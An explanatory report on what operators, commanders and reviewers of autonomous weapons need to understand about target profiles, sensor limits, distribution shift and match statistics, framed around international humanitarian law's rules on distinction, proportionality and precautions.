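# What operators of autonomous weapons must understand: targeting triggers, sensor limits, known uncertainties and the legal duty to explain

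## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean to understand one?

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further action by a human operator. Such weapons have existed for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it since, according to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Newer weapons can use cameras and machine-learning software, which works out its own rules from example data, to search for target vehicles among other vehicles on the ground, instead of missiles in an empty sky.

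Operators who launch an autonomous weapon leave the last steps of an attack to a machine, so they must know beforehand how the machine will carry them out. The kind of knowledge they need depends on how the weapon works.

### From activation to strike

Often long before the mission, people decide which kind of object the weapon may attack, describe it in terms that a sensor can register, and set how close a match must be. The stored description is called the target profile. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives examples of what a profile may contain. For a type of military vehicle, these include its shape, how it appears to infrared sensors or radar, how fast it moves and in which direction. For a particular attack, someone then sets an area and a length of time, and activates the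 weapon.

From that point the weapon runs by itself. Its sensors collect signals such as heat, light, movement, sound or radio emissions. Software picks out objects from the background and compares each one with the profile. If the match is close enough, the weapon fires, dives or detonates. If several objects match, the software may have to rank them. An operator may be watching and able to call off the strike, but as Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) point out in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, the weapon does not by default need human input to go ahead.

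An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, because a simple heat sensor with a fixed threshold can do the matching. Sari notes that the usual working assumption is that people set the category of target and the weapon finds members of it.

### Which weapons fit the definition

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that no definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. The most frequently cited one is in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which defines it as a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC's definition is similar.

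Diplomats prefer the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. They have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which the treaty's member states take part, has led the talks since 2017. Its June 2026 draft covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator.

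States disagreed over those three verbs. Sari traces how "identify" appeared in the 2024 drafts, was dropped in May 2025 and returned that December. States that wanted it removed feared that if a weapon had to perform all three functions by itself to count, having a person approve the machine's proposals without scrutiny might take it outside the definition. States that wanted to keep it feared that a looser definition would cover ordinary homing missiles. Sari suggests focusing less on the verbs and more on which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine. That test is more useful for deciding what an operator must understand, because the tasks left to the machine are the ones the operator has to foresee.

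Missile defence systems are the standard example of autonomous weapons. Once activated, the Phalanx searches for and detects targets, evaluates the threat they pose, tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input. But Sari records that the United Kingdom argued in 2018 that the Phalanx only detects targets within parameters set by its controller, and does not select them through its own reasoning. Few current definitions would exclude the Phalanx for that reason.

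The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area before it attacks), is an even clearer example. Its users can launch it without knowing where any target is. It flies to its assigned area, searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of known hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack. An ordinary anti-radar missile may home on the same kind of signal, but its operator chooses which radar to attack before firing.

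Drones with automatic terminal guidance mostly fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A pilot chooses the target by marking a vehicle on a video screen, and software steers the drone onto it for the last stretch of flight. The ICRC says that autonomy in "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a system an autonomous weapon. The GGE's June draft likewise excluded systems where the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

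Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend on how it is set up. Sari discusses the SPICE-250, a guided munition with automatic target recognition. In standard use, the operator assigns each weapon its target. According to the manufacturer, the user's own policy and rules of engagement determine whether the weapon may strike something else if it cannot find that target. The same hardware could therefore be an autonomous weapon on one mission and not on the next, so an operator must know which mode is running to know which kind of weapon it is.

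Sources disagree on whether land mines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated ones, since a passing person or vehicle sets them off with no further human decision. Sari leaves them out because a mine only reacts and does not search or compare, and the GGE has treated them as a matter for a separate protocol. Either way, a user can understand how a mine works without knowing who will set it off.

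### Why knowledge matters more than with a rifle

A soldier with a rifle chooses which person or object to aim at and when to fire. The soldier can be mistaken about what is there, but needs to know very little about how the rifle works to know what the bullet is supposed to hit.

An autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its strike. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) say the core problem is that the user neither knows nor chooses the specific target, timing or location. The last human judgement may come before anyone has seen the object the weapon will hit. The user must therefore rely on knowledge of the weapon and the place where it will operate, instead of seeing the target.

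The size of the gap varies widely. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explain why the Phalanx and the similar Goalkeeper have caused so much less worry than newer weapons. Each stays in one position, so the user knows roughly where it will apply force. The user is there with it and notices when the situation changes. And the target profile is a simple one, a projectile in the sky. A mobile weapon that uses learned recognition software to search for vehicles over a wide area has none of these advantages. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that such a weapon may be operating beyond the range of its data link, where nobody can stop it if it begins a mistaken attack.

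The law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), gives these practical worries a legal edge. Three of its principles govern attacks:

- Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack that one may expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
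- Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm.

These principles call for judgements about particular people, objects and places. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make at least some of those judgements about objects the weapon has not yet found, so lawyers disagree about how much understanding the law demands.

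### What "understanding" covers

Kayser and Pletsch argue that operators need a "functional understanding" of an autonomous weapon, which means knowing how it will behave in the place where it is used, what will trigger it, and how their own settings, such as limits on time and area, change the result. They compare the weapon with a car, whose driver must know what the pedals and the wheel will do but not how the engine works. They want this understanding to let operators predict the effects of an attack and explain them afterwards.

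This seems about the right level to aim for, but it combines several things that can each be present without the others. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, starts with two of them, that a system should do what people expect and that it should do so for reasons people can understand. Policy papers add more, often without saying how the terms differ, so the meanings are listed separately below.

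| Property | Meaning | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | How far a given person can grasp what the weapon does and will do | Does this operator know what will set it off? |
| Explainability | How far people can give reasons for the weapon's outputs in terms a person can use | Why did it strike that lorry? |
| Predictability | How far people can foresee its behaviour and effects in given circumstances | What will it do over this valley tomorrow? |
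| Reliability | How consistently it performs as intended under stated conditions | How often does it strike what it should? |
| Traceability | The ability to reconstruct afterwards the data, versions and steps that led to an output | What did the sensor record, and which software was running? |
| Transparency | How much information about the weapon its makers and users disclose, and to whom | Who may see the test results? |

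Suppose a weapon recognises tanks with a neural network, a form of machine learning whose calculations are too many and too tangled for a person to follow. In long trials over open desert, it picks out the right vehicles 98 times in 100. It is predictable over that desert, at least in the sense that a commander can say how often it will go wrong. It is also opaque, because nobody can say which features of the image the network relies on. This opacity may do little harm while the weapon is used over the same desert. Over snow, however, the trial results no longer apply, and nobody understands the network well enough to work out how the weapon will perform.

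A weapon can be easy to explain and still be very unreliable. Suppose a much cruder weapon attacks anything larger than a car and hotter than a set temperature. Anyone can explain each of its strikes in a sentence, but if its purpose is to destroy tanks, it will also attack buses and burning lorries by mistake.

A weapon can also be reliable without being predictable in the way a commander most needs. Even if a Harpy matched every signal correctly, its user would still not know which radar it would hit, or when. The literature distinguishes technical predictability, roughly whether the machine responds consistently to the same inputs, from operational predictability, which concerns what will happen in an actual mission. The legal scholar Rain Liivoja examines this distinction in a forthcoming paper. In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance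 of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Liivoja warns that predictability is entangled with reliability, traceability and explainability, and concludes that any future treaty should spell out what it requires in substance.

Traceability requires less than explainability. A complete log might show that the software gave an object a score of 0.93 against a threshold of 0.90, and which version of the software did so, without showing why the score was so high. However, *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) cautions that models built to give explanations can be just as opaque in practice as models that give none.

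Transparency is the most loosely used of these words, and *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) finds people applying it to nearly everything in the table. The paper more helpfully separates internal transparency, which is what a military's own operators can know about a system, from external transparency, which is what the military shares with allies, rivals or the public. A weapon could be fully transparent to its crew and secret from everyone else, and Marijan expects armed forces to be much more willing to provide internal transparency.

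### Who needs to understand what

Whether a weapon is understandable depends on the person as well as the weapon. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that reliability, too, should be judged for a given task and a given user. Bruun and colleagues use "user" to cover both operators and commanders. Kayser and Pletsch do much the same to keep their text readable, but admit that this oversimplifies, since several people make separate decisions in any military operation. At least five roles call for different knowledge.

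Developers, who design, train and test the weapon, need the most technical detail. They need to know what the training data contained, what the tests left out, and which software changes altered the weapon's behaviour. They may know little about where a commander will send it.

The weapon reviewer carries out a legal check before the weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty containing most of the rules on attacks, requires the treaty's parties to make this check. The reviewer must decide whether armed forces can use the weapon lawfully in the circumstances they normally expect, and needs test evidence and a clear statement of the test conditions to do so. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, argues in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* that a legal requirement of explicability would give reviewers a firmer basis for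 scrutiny.

The commander, who decides on the attack, needs to know what else in the chosen area could match the target profile, how that might change while the weapon is active, and how far the test results can be trusted in this terrain and weather. The operator, who activates and supervises the weapon, needs much of the same knowledge in a form that is usable within minutes or seconds: what will trigger the weapon, which mode it is in, what a malfunction looks like, and how long there is to intervene. The ICRC observes that opacity can prevent people from understanding a weapon at the legal review, at the moment of use, or at both. A reviewer who has months to study a weapon and engineers to consult may understand it quite well even if its operator does not.

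After a strike, an investigator has to establish whether the weapon, its settings, the intelligence or the decision to attack caused the outcome. The investigator needs a record of what the sensors registered and what the software did with that data during the strike, because even a thorough understanding of how the weapon generally behaves is not enough. That record exists only if the weapon was designed to keep it.

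## What must an operator know about what triggers the weapon?

No sensor can detect whether an object is a military objective, meaning one that an attack may lawfully hit. Designers instead choose features that a sensor can measure, such as heat, weight or a disturbance in a magnetic field, as a proxy for the target. The weapon then applies force to anything in the area that gives the right readings, whether or not anyone meant to hit it.

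In the discussion paper *Target Profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from those that apply it to a "what". With a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb, a person judges that a target is in a certain place at a certain time. A land mine or a missile-defence gun applies force to anything that matches its target profile. That profile is a weight for many land mines, the shape of a heat source for some anti-armour weapons, and the sound of a ship for some torpedoes.

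A target profile can only approximate what its designers intended the weapon to strike. If they define it narrowly, the weapon will ignore real targets that give slightly unusual readings, and if they define it loosely, the profile will cover things nobody meant to hit. Moyes adds that an unintended strike becomes more likely the longer the weapon runs and the more kinds of object it encounters.

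### Intended, matched and lawful targets

Article 36 pictures the mismatch as two overlapping circles, the things the user intends to hit and the things that match the profile. The law adds a third, the things the user may lawfully hit. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars generally meet the first condition by their nature, while a hotel might meet it only while troops are staying there.

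An object can stop being a lawful target without any change that a sensor could register. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carried troops for a time and went back to purely civilian use before the strike. Its shape, size and engine heat were the same in both uses. The ICRC expects fewer mistaken strikes when the targets are objects that are military by nature, partly because these are easier to tell apart from civilian ones. For example, a merchant ship is unlikely to match a profile for a type of enemy submarine, but trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily match a profile for similar utility trucks that soldiers have taken over.

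Imagine a loitering weapon, the example munition, that searches a patch of ground for armoured vehicles. It carries a daylight camera and a thermal camera. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of pictures of enemy tanks and tracked troop carriers, and the network gives each object in view a score for how well it matches. The operator sets a search area of up to 25 square kilometres and a search time of up to 30 minutes. The munition has one warhead and dives on the first object whose score passes a fixed threshold. Here is how the three circles might fall for some of the objects below it:

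| Object in the search area | Does the user intend to hit it? | Does it match the profile? | May the user lawfully hit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy tank in working order, alone in a field | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enemy tank under branches and a thermal net | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enemy command post in a barn | No | No | Yes |
| Enemy armoured ambulance | No | Yes | No |
| Tracked excavator on a building site | No | Yes | No |
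| Enemy tank beside a crowded clinic | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not, because of the likely harm to civilians |

Only the answers about matching describe anything in the munition's software. The software does not distinguish between the ambulance, the excavator and the two uncovered tanks. To keep the munition away from the ambulance and the clinic, the user has to know that they are there and draw the search area to exclude them.

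Sari concludes that target selection is never fully automatic, even in a plainly autonomous weapon. In the ordinary sense, selecting means choosing among alternatives according to some criteria. Under NATO's targeting procedure, staff do this in many steps. They apply political limits, check the intelligence, ask lawyers whether each candidate is a lawful target, rank those that remain, and identify the object again just before the attack. An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of this process, after people have chosen the category of target and built the profile.

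Staff may establish that mobile rocket launchers, as a class, are military objectives, but as Sari observes, that does not settle whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The weapon determines which it is, using the proxy.

### Thresholds, emission libraries and trained networks

How much a user can say in advance about the trigger depends largely on how the designers built the profile.

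A pressure mine has the simplest kind of trigger. In Article 36's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150 kilograms. Anyone who knows these thresholds can predict whether an untested object will set off the mine. A child on foot will set off the first mine but not the second, and a loaded tractor, a school bus or a tank will set off either. The user can state the trigger completely, but nearly every vehicle on the road would meet it.

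A weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine has the same weakness. Its user may want to destroy armoured vehicles, but any car with a warm engine also fits the profile. Moyes points out that if the weapon can strike only once, its chance of hitting something military depends on how much civilian traffic is nearby. Suppose 4 armoured vehicles and 12 civilian ones are running their engines, and the weapon is equally likely to come across any of them first. Its chance of hitting an armoured vehicle is then 4 in 16, or one in four. Moyes also warns against testing such a weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that it attacks only armoured vehicles, since the tests would not show what else triggers it.

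An emission library is far more selective. The Harpy, an anti-radar munition, compares radar signals with a stored list, so its user can name the radars on the list and say that the munition will ignore a bus, a tank or a silent radar. Sari notes a further advantage, which is that the hostile air-defence signal the Harpy matches also defines the category of target, so the proxy and the military objective very nearly coincide.

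The operator of a loitering munition programmed to engage only radars can say precisely which radars will trigger a strike, but has to find out by other means who might be standing beside them. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) cites a report that some of these munitions cannot recognise civilians or civilian objects right next to a radar. The munition compares the radar signals it detects with its library, and people sheltering behind a radar vehicle emit no such signal.

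When software learns a target profile, nobody specifies a weight or signature that will trigger the weapon. Sari gives the example of the SPICE-250, whose maker says its deep-learning software learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike. As the weapon approaches, the software compares images from its sensor with those characteristics. The learned features serve as proxies for the legally relevant ones, and Sari observes that the weapon's reliability depends on how closely the two agree. The user can state which types of target the developers trained the software on and what happened in trials, but this information doesn't provide a rule for predicting how the weapon will respond to other objects.

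### The facts a user would need

Article 36 does not expect a commander to know the sensor values that make up a profile. The commander needs to know their practical implications, meaning all the things that are likely to trigger the weapon, intended or not. For the example munition, that might come to a short sheet like this one, with invented entries:

| Trigger fact | Entry for the example munition |
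|---|---|
| Objects included | Three types of enemy tank and two types of tracked troop carrier, moving or parked, by day or night |
| Objects known to match wrongly | Tracked excavators; bulldozers; armoured ambulances; tanks that are still hot after burning out; friendly tanks of the same types |
| Objects excluded | Cars, buses and wheeled lorries, none of which passed the threshold in trials |
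| Objects and conditions not tried | Combine harvesters; vehicles on trailers; any vehicle under snow |
| Changes after launch | None: the profile and the threshold stay fixed |

The list of wrong matches is the hardest to compile and the easiest to misread, because a blank list could mean either that nothing else matches or that nobody tried anything else. The list of untried objects shows the user which is true. The difference also matters legally, because the ICRC regards it as an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it, and if so, what.

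The excluded objects on this sheet are ones that did not match the target profile. Some participants in the international talks have suggested also giving weapons profiles of things that should prevent a strike, so that the instruction becomes "attack x, unless y or z is nearby", with an ambulance as the usual example of y. Article 36 sees several problems with this. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are harder to see in some conditions. The user would also have to predict how the two sets of profiles will interact. And a list of exceptions protects only what matches it, whereas the law presumes that any object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary.

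Moyes finds the idea more manageable in a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the setting is controlled and protected objects can appear there in only a few ways. But Moyes suggests that operators should not count on exclusions of any kind when they estimate the civilian harm an attack may cause. With the example munition, operators would plan as if it might still strike a bus in the search area, however well the trials went.

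### "Things that look like tanks"

For some learned profiles, it may be impossible to fill in such a sheet with any confidence. In *Article 36 Podcast episode 5*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) expect a user to be able to say before launch which external conditions will make the weapon apply force.

Moyes argues that if nobody can tell which characteristics a tank-recognition network relies on, the user can describe the weapon's trigger only by referring back to the intention. The user wants to attack tanks, and the weapon will attack things that look like tanks. People know what looks like a tank to them, but the network may rely on something quite different. The 2019 paper from Article 36 notes that such software may mistake an object for a target even when a person could see no resemblance between them. In that case "looks like a tank" means only "gets a high score from this network",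 which doesn't tell the user what will get a high score.

The user has lost the ability to reason about new cases. If users know that a weapon responds to engine heat, they can predict without any trial that it may attack an idling bus and will probably ignore the same bus after a night in the depot. They can't make a similar prediction about a combine harvester or a fuel tank lying on its side if all they know is that a network learned from pictures of tanks. Minor and Moyes think this inability to predict rules out some learned profiles, although Moyes puts it cautiously, writing that "certain forms of current machine learning" "might be considered" unacceptable.

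One can argue that testing makes knowledge of the features unnecessary. Moyes himself partly supports this view in an earlier paper, where he asks only that commanders know the practical implications of a profile and relies on testing to identify them. Testers could put hundreds of vehicles in front of the example munition and record which ones it tries to attack. The list would be useful even if nobody learned why it included the excavator. Salmanowitz suggests that software that explains its outputs could also show testers which stimuli a weapon responds to. The debate could then move on to whether the weapon is accurate enough.

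The reply is convincing where few kinds of object are present, as in a stretch of desert far from any road, because testers can try every type of vehicle found there. It is less convincing for farmland or a town, where many more kinds of object are present. Testing 200 types of vehicle from 8 viewing angles and 3 heights, in 5 kinds of weather and 4 states of load or cover, would take 96,000 trials at one per combination. That total excludes other objects, such as sheds, wrecks and water tanks.

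In practice, testers try a sample of objects and assume that similar objects will get similar results. This is reasonably safe for an engine-heat profile, because the testers know which similarity counts, but with a learned profile they are guessing, since the network may give very different scores to two objects that seem alike to a person. The network's opacity, which the reply tried to set aside, therefore still matters for objects the testers didn't try. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says more generally that formal methods and simulations can only partially assess military AI systems, and that the systems' opacity further limits reliable evaluation.

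Testing a learned profile therefore produces a list of observed triggers rather than a rule like the one a physical threshold provides. That list may well be enough for a short search over a small, recently surveyed area, but it would be a poor basis for sending the munition over a town. Moyes's argument is most convincing for the town, and seems too strong as an objection to learned profiles everywhere.

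### Profiles that change after launch

A list of triggers is useful only if the weapon strikes using the same profile that the testers examined. A weapon whose software kept learning in flight would not meet this condition. Minor and colleagues consider such weapons plainly unacceptable, because no user can explain in advance a profile that does not yet exist. The ICRC likewise warns that a weapon whose functioning changes during an attack may apply force in circumstances its user did not foresee.

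Manufacturers' talk of "learning" can leave unclear whether a weapon's target profile changes after launch. The maker of the SPICE-250 says that the weapon learns a target's characteristics before the strike, which is compatible with a profile that stays fixed from launch onwards. Sari considers a weapon that adjusts the profile by itself, or adjusts how certain a match must be. Such a weapon would begin to blur the line between applying a category that people have defined and making a new one. The threshold matters as much as the learned features. If the example munition lowered its threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 in flight, a whole class of farm tractors might meet the trigger conditions even though the network had not changed.

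States in the CCW talks have generally said that a significant change in how a weapon functions calls for a new weapon review. Article 36 anticipates that a state could defend such weapons by arguing that its reviewers had already approved their capacity to alter their own profiles, so later alterations do not change the weapons. Moyes thinks this would defeat the purpose of the review, because what a weapon treats as a target is critical to any legal understanding of it.

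Moyes does not object to new profiles between missions, as long as the state has approved them for that weapon and the commander understands them. The operator still has to check whether technicians have loaded a new profile since the operator's last training on the example munition, because the old list of excavators and ambulances may no longer be right.

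## What can the sensors and the software get wrong?

A list of triggers is reliable only while the example munition's cameras deliver a usable picture and its software processes that picture as it did in trials. Rain can spoil the picture, and the software can give a high score to a clear picture of the wrong thing. An operator can check the weather before launch, but cannot tell from the outside of the munition how its network will perform in a landscape missing from its training pictures.

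### What each sensor measures

A visible-light camera records reflected light as a grid of pixels. It needs daylight or a lamp, and fog, smoke, dust and glare weaken the contrast between an object and its background. Distance also reduces the detail in the image. Suppose one pixel of the example munition's daylight camera covers 20 centimetres at a range of 1 kilometre. A tank 7 metres long then spans 35 pixels. At 2 kilometres it spans 17 or 18, and its height in the picture also halves, so the software has a quarter as many pixels with which to tell a tank from an excavator.

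A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that objects give off, which depends mainly on how warm their surfaces are. It works in the dark, and a running engine stands out against cold ground. But a tank parked overnight can cool to nearly the temperature of the field around it. Around dawn and dusk, vehicles and ground warm or cool at different speeds, and the contrast between them may briefly vanish. Sun-heated rocks and metal roofs also appear as warm shapes. Heavy rain and thick fog absorb much of the radiation before it reaches the camera. Painted markings, including those that identify an ambulance, may not show up because the paint is as warm as the metal beneath it.

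Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, and a shift in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image, and it works at night and in nearly any weather. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey from China's National University of Defense Technology, lists what makes these images hard to interpret. A grainy pattern called speckle covers them. Trees and buildings also return echoes (clutter), and some waves bounce off several surfaces before they come back. Even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes, so images of one type of vehicle vary more and different types become harder to tell apart.

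A passive radio receiver measures the frequency, timing and direction of other people's transmissions without sending out any of its own, as the Harpy does when it searches for radars. Hills can block a signal, buildings can reflect it so that it seems to come from elsewhere, and a busy area may contain many transmitters. The receiver cannot detect a radar that is not transmitting, and Kayser and Pletsch note that air-defence crews switch some systems off to avoid detection. The stored library of radar signals can also fall out of date when the owner of a radar changes its settings.

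Partial concealment affects all of these sensors except perhaps the last, and the loss depends on the kind of cover as well as the area hidden. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Dutch research organisation TNO in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*. They covered increasing amounts of photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with grey shapes that imitated a wall, a row of bars, rain or snow, then had general-purpose image-recognition models name the vehicle. One of the stronger models named 81% of the clear photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when vertical bars hid about 80% of the picture, but by 60.2 points when simulated rain hid the same amount. Maps of which pixels influenced another of the models suggest why. Under solid cover, the influential pixels were still on the visible parts of the vehicle,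 but scattered streaks shifted them towards the background.

Grey streaks only roughly imitate weather, and no real shower hides 80% of a scene. The practical lesson is only that an operator who can easily see a tank through falling snow should not assume the software can.

Decoys are a different sort of problem, because the sensor may be working perfectly and the imitation tank really does match the target profile.

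Designers often combine sensors to compensate for the weaknesses of each. Kayser and Pletsch describe this "sensor data fusion" as a way to get better accuracy than any single sensor allows. It helps most when the sensors fail under different conditions. When the example munition's daylight camera fails at night, its other camera still works, but thick fog degrades both, so having a second camera offers little protection.

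### When the place of use differs from the training data

A network trained on pictures of tanks on dry grassland in summer may learn features of the grassland and the season as well as of the tanks. Distribution shift is the difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and tested and those in which it is used. It can come from a new season, a new camera, a different flying height, or extra armour that crews have welded to their vehicles. Fighting also changes a place, so software that worked well in a district in March may work less well there by October.

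*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists such a mismatch as one of the four most common data problems in autonomous systems. The other three are incomplete data, low-quality data and false data.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. A group of European research institutes and defence firms filmed people, civilian cars and vans, and military vehicles such as T-72 tanks, from drones in France and from the ground in Norway. The group then ran eight families of publicly available detectors on the footage. Nobody outside the group had seen it, so no detector could have been trained on it. The best detector reached an average precision of about 29%, where a perfect detector would reach 100%. Average precision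 combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, so 29% is not the share of vehicles it found. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector exceeded 10% for objects filmed from the air with an area below 32 by 32 pixels, which would include the tank at 2 kilometres.

These figures are little guide to how often a fielded weapon goes wrong. Weapon developers train their software on their own military data, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is "still crucial". Some of the low scores also came from detectors that found a tank but left its gun barrel outside the box they drew. But the task was much easier than a weapon's, because the group counted both tanks and vans as "vehicles" and the software did not have to tell them apart.

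Further training on a different kind of data can help in one setting and hurt in another. After the group gave one detector extra training on civilian drone footage, its average precision rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial pictures but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground pictures. The TNO study of vehicle photographs has a similar result. Retraining the last layer of one model on military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 88.0%. van Woerden and colleagues report accuracy in snow as a share of each model's accuracy on clear photographs, and this share fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying these shares by the accuracies on clear photographs gives an average accuracy, over all amounts of snow, of roughly 30% before retraining and 32% after, so the retrained model lost almost all of its large advantage in snow.

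Zhou and colleagues report that recent methods for recognising vehicles in radar images score close to the maximum on the standard image collection, but that performance often drops when the viewing angle, the sensor setting or the configuration of the vehicle changes. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, mostly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, measured such a drop in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). They trained 50 copies of one network on the same simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle, varying only the random numbers from which training started.

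| Test images | Average accuracy | Worst copy | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, from familiar angles | 94% | 73% | 100% |
| Real, from familiar angles | 79% | 70% | 87% |
| Real, from a much higher angle | 54% | 11% | 96% |

The average in the last row is rough because it rests on only 114 images of two types of vehicle. But every copy was tested on the same images, so a lucky choice of images cannot explain a spread from 11% to 96%. Copies that performed similarly on familiar images performed very differently on unfamiliar ones. For an operator, this means that trial results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. A retrained version may match the old one in every condition testers have tried and still behave differently in others.

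Developers can fill gaps in their data with simulated images, as Rainey and colleagues did, and for rare vehicles they may have no choice. UNIDIR calls this "no panacea". In the radar experiment, copies of the classifier trained on plain simulated images correctly identified only 11% to 26% of real images. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised this to between 73% and 92%, but the researchers had used the same real images to choose the amount of noise.

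### How often is a match right?

Suppose that in clear weather the example munition detects 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly matches 1% of civilian ones. These figures, like all those for the munition, are invented. Whether these rates are good enough depends on how many vehicles of each kind are in the search area.

Take an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. On average the munition would match 9.5 of the armoured vehicles and 10 of the civilian ones, so 9.5 out of 19.5 matches, or 49%, would be right. In general, if A is the number of armoured vehicles, C the number of civilian ones, d the detection rate and f the rate of wrong matches, then:

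share of matches that are right = (d × A) ÷ (d × A + f × C)

The table applies this to two more settings, one with less traffic and one in fog, where the detection rate falls to 80% and the rate of wrong matches rises to 5%.

| Setting | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are right | Share of all vehicles sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 armoured, 100 civilian, clear | 9.5 | 1 | 90% | 98.6% |
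| 10 armoured, 1,000 civilian, clear | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 99.0% |
| 10 armoured, 1,000 civilian, fog | 8 | 50 | 14% | 94.9% |

If the munition is equally likely to come across any of the matching vehicles first, the fourth column also gives the chance that its single warhead hits an armoured vehicle.

The last column shows what people often mean by "accuracy", and it is nearly useless here. Accuracy is slightly higher in the second row than in the first, although the munition is far more dangerous there, because the figure includes the 990 civilian vehicles that the software correctly leaves alone. A manufacturer could truthfully call the munition 99% accurate in a place where about half of its strikes would hit civilian vehicles, so an accuracy figure is of little use to a commander without a description of the setting.

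The munition is also the same in the first and second rows. A market day or a column of people fleeing the fighting could multiply the traffic during a single 30-minute search.

In fog, the share of matches that are right falls almost entirely because wrong matches become more common. If fog only lowered the detection rate to 80%, that share would fall from 49% to 44%. If it only raised the rate of wrong matches to 5%, the share would fall to 16%. Testers who drove only tanks past the munition on a foggy day would miss most of this drop, because they would measure the detection rate but not the rate of wrong matches.

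The 1% is an average, and the operator should ask whether the risk differs between types of vehicle. Every civilian vehicle might have a 1 in 100 chance of matching. Or cars, buses and lorries might never match and tracked excavators always match, with excavators making up one in every hundred vehicles in the trials. The second case is much easier to manage. The munition would be fairly safe on a motorway but very dangerous on a building site, and an operator who knew this could draw the search area to exclude building sites.

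### What a confidence score is worth

When the example munition, whose threshold is 0.90, gives an object a score of 0.97, this means a 97% chance that the object is an armoured vehicle only if the software is well calibrated. Software is well calibrated when its scores match how often they turn out to be right. For example, about 70% of all objects with scores near 0.70 should be armoured vehicles.

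A common measure of the disagreement is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the objects into bands by score. In each band they take the gap between the average score, s, and the share of objects that really are targets, p. They then average the gaps, giving each band a weight according to the number of objects in it, n, out of the total, N:

ECE = sum over all bands of (n ÷ N) × |s − p|

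Suppose testers show the munition 1,000 armoured and 1,000 civilian vehicles in clear weather. The fourth column below gives the results, and the last column shows what they would mean over the area with 10 armoured and 1,000 civilian vehicles, if the software responded to each kind of vehicle as it did in the trials.

| Score | Average score | Vehicles in the trials | Share armoured in the trials | Share armoured in the search area |
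|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.97 | 960 | 99% | 49% |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.70 | 50 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.00 to 0.50 | 0.05 | 990 | 2% | Less than 0.1% |

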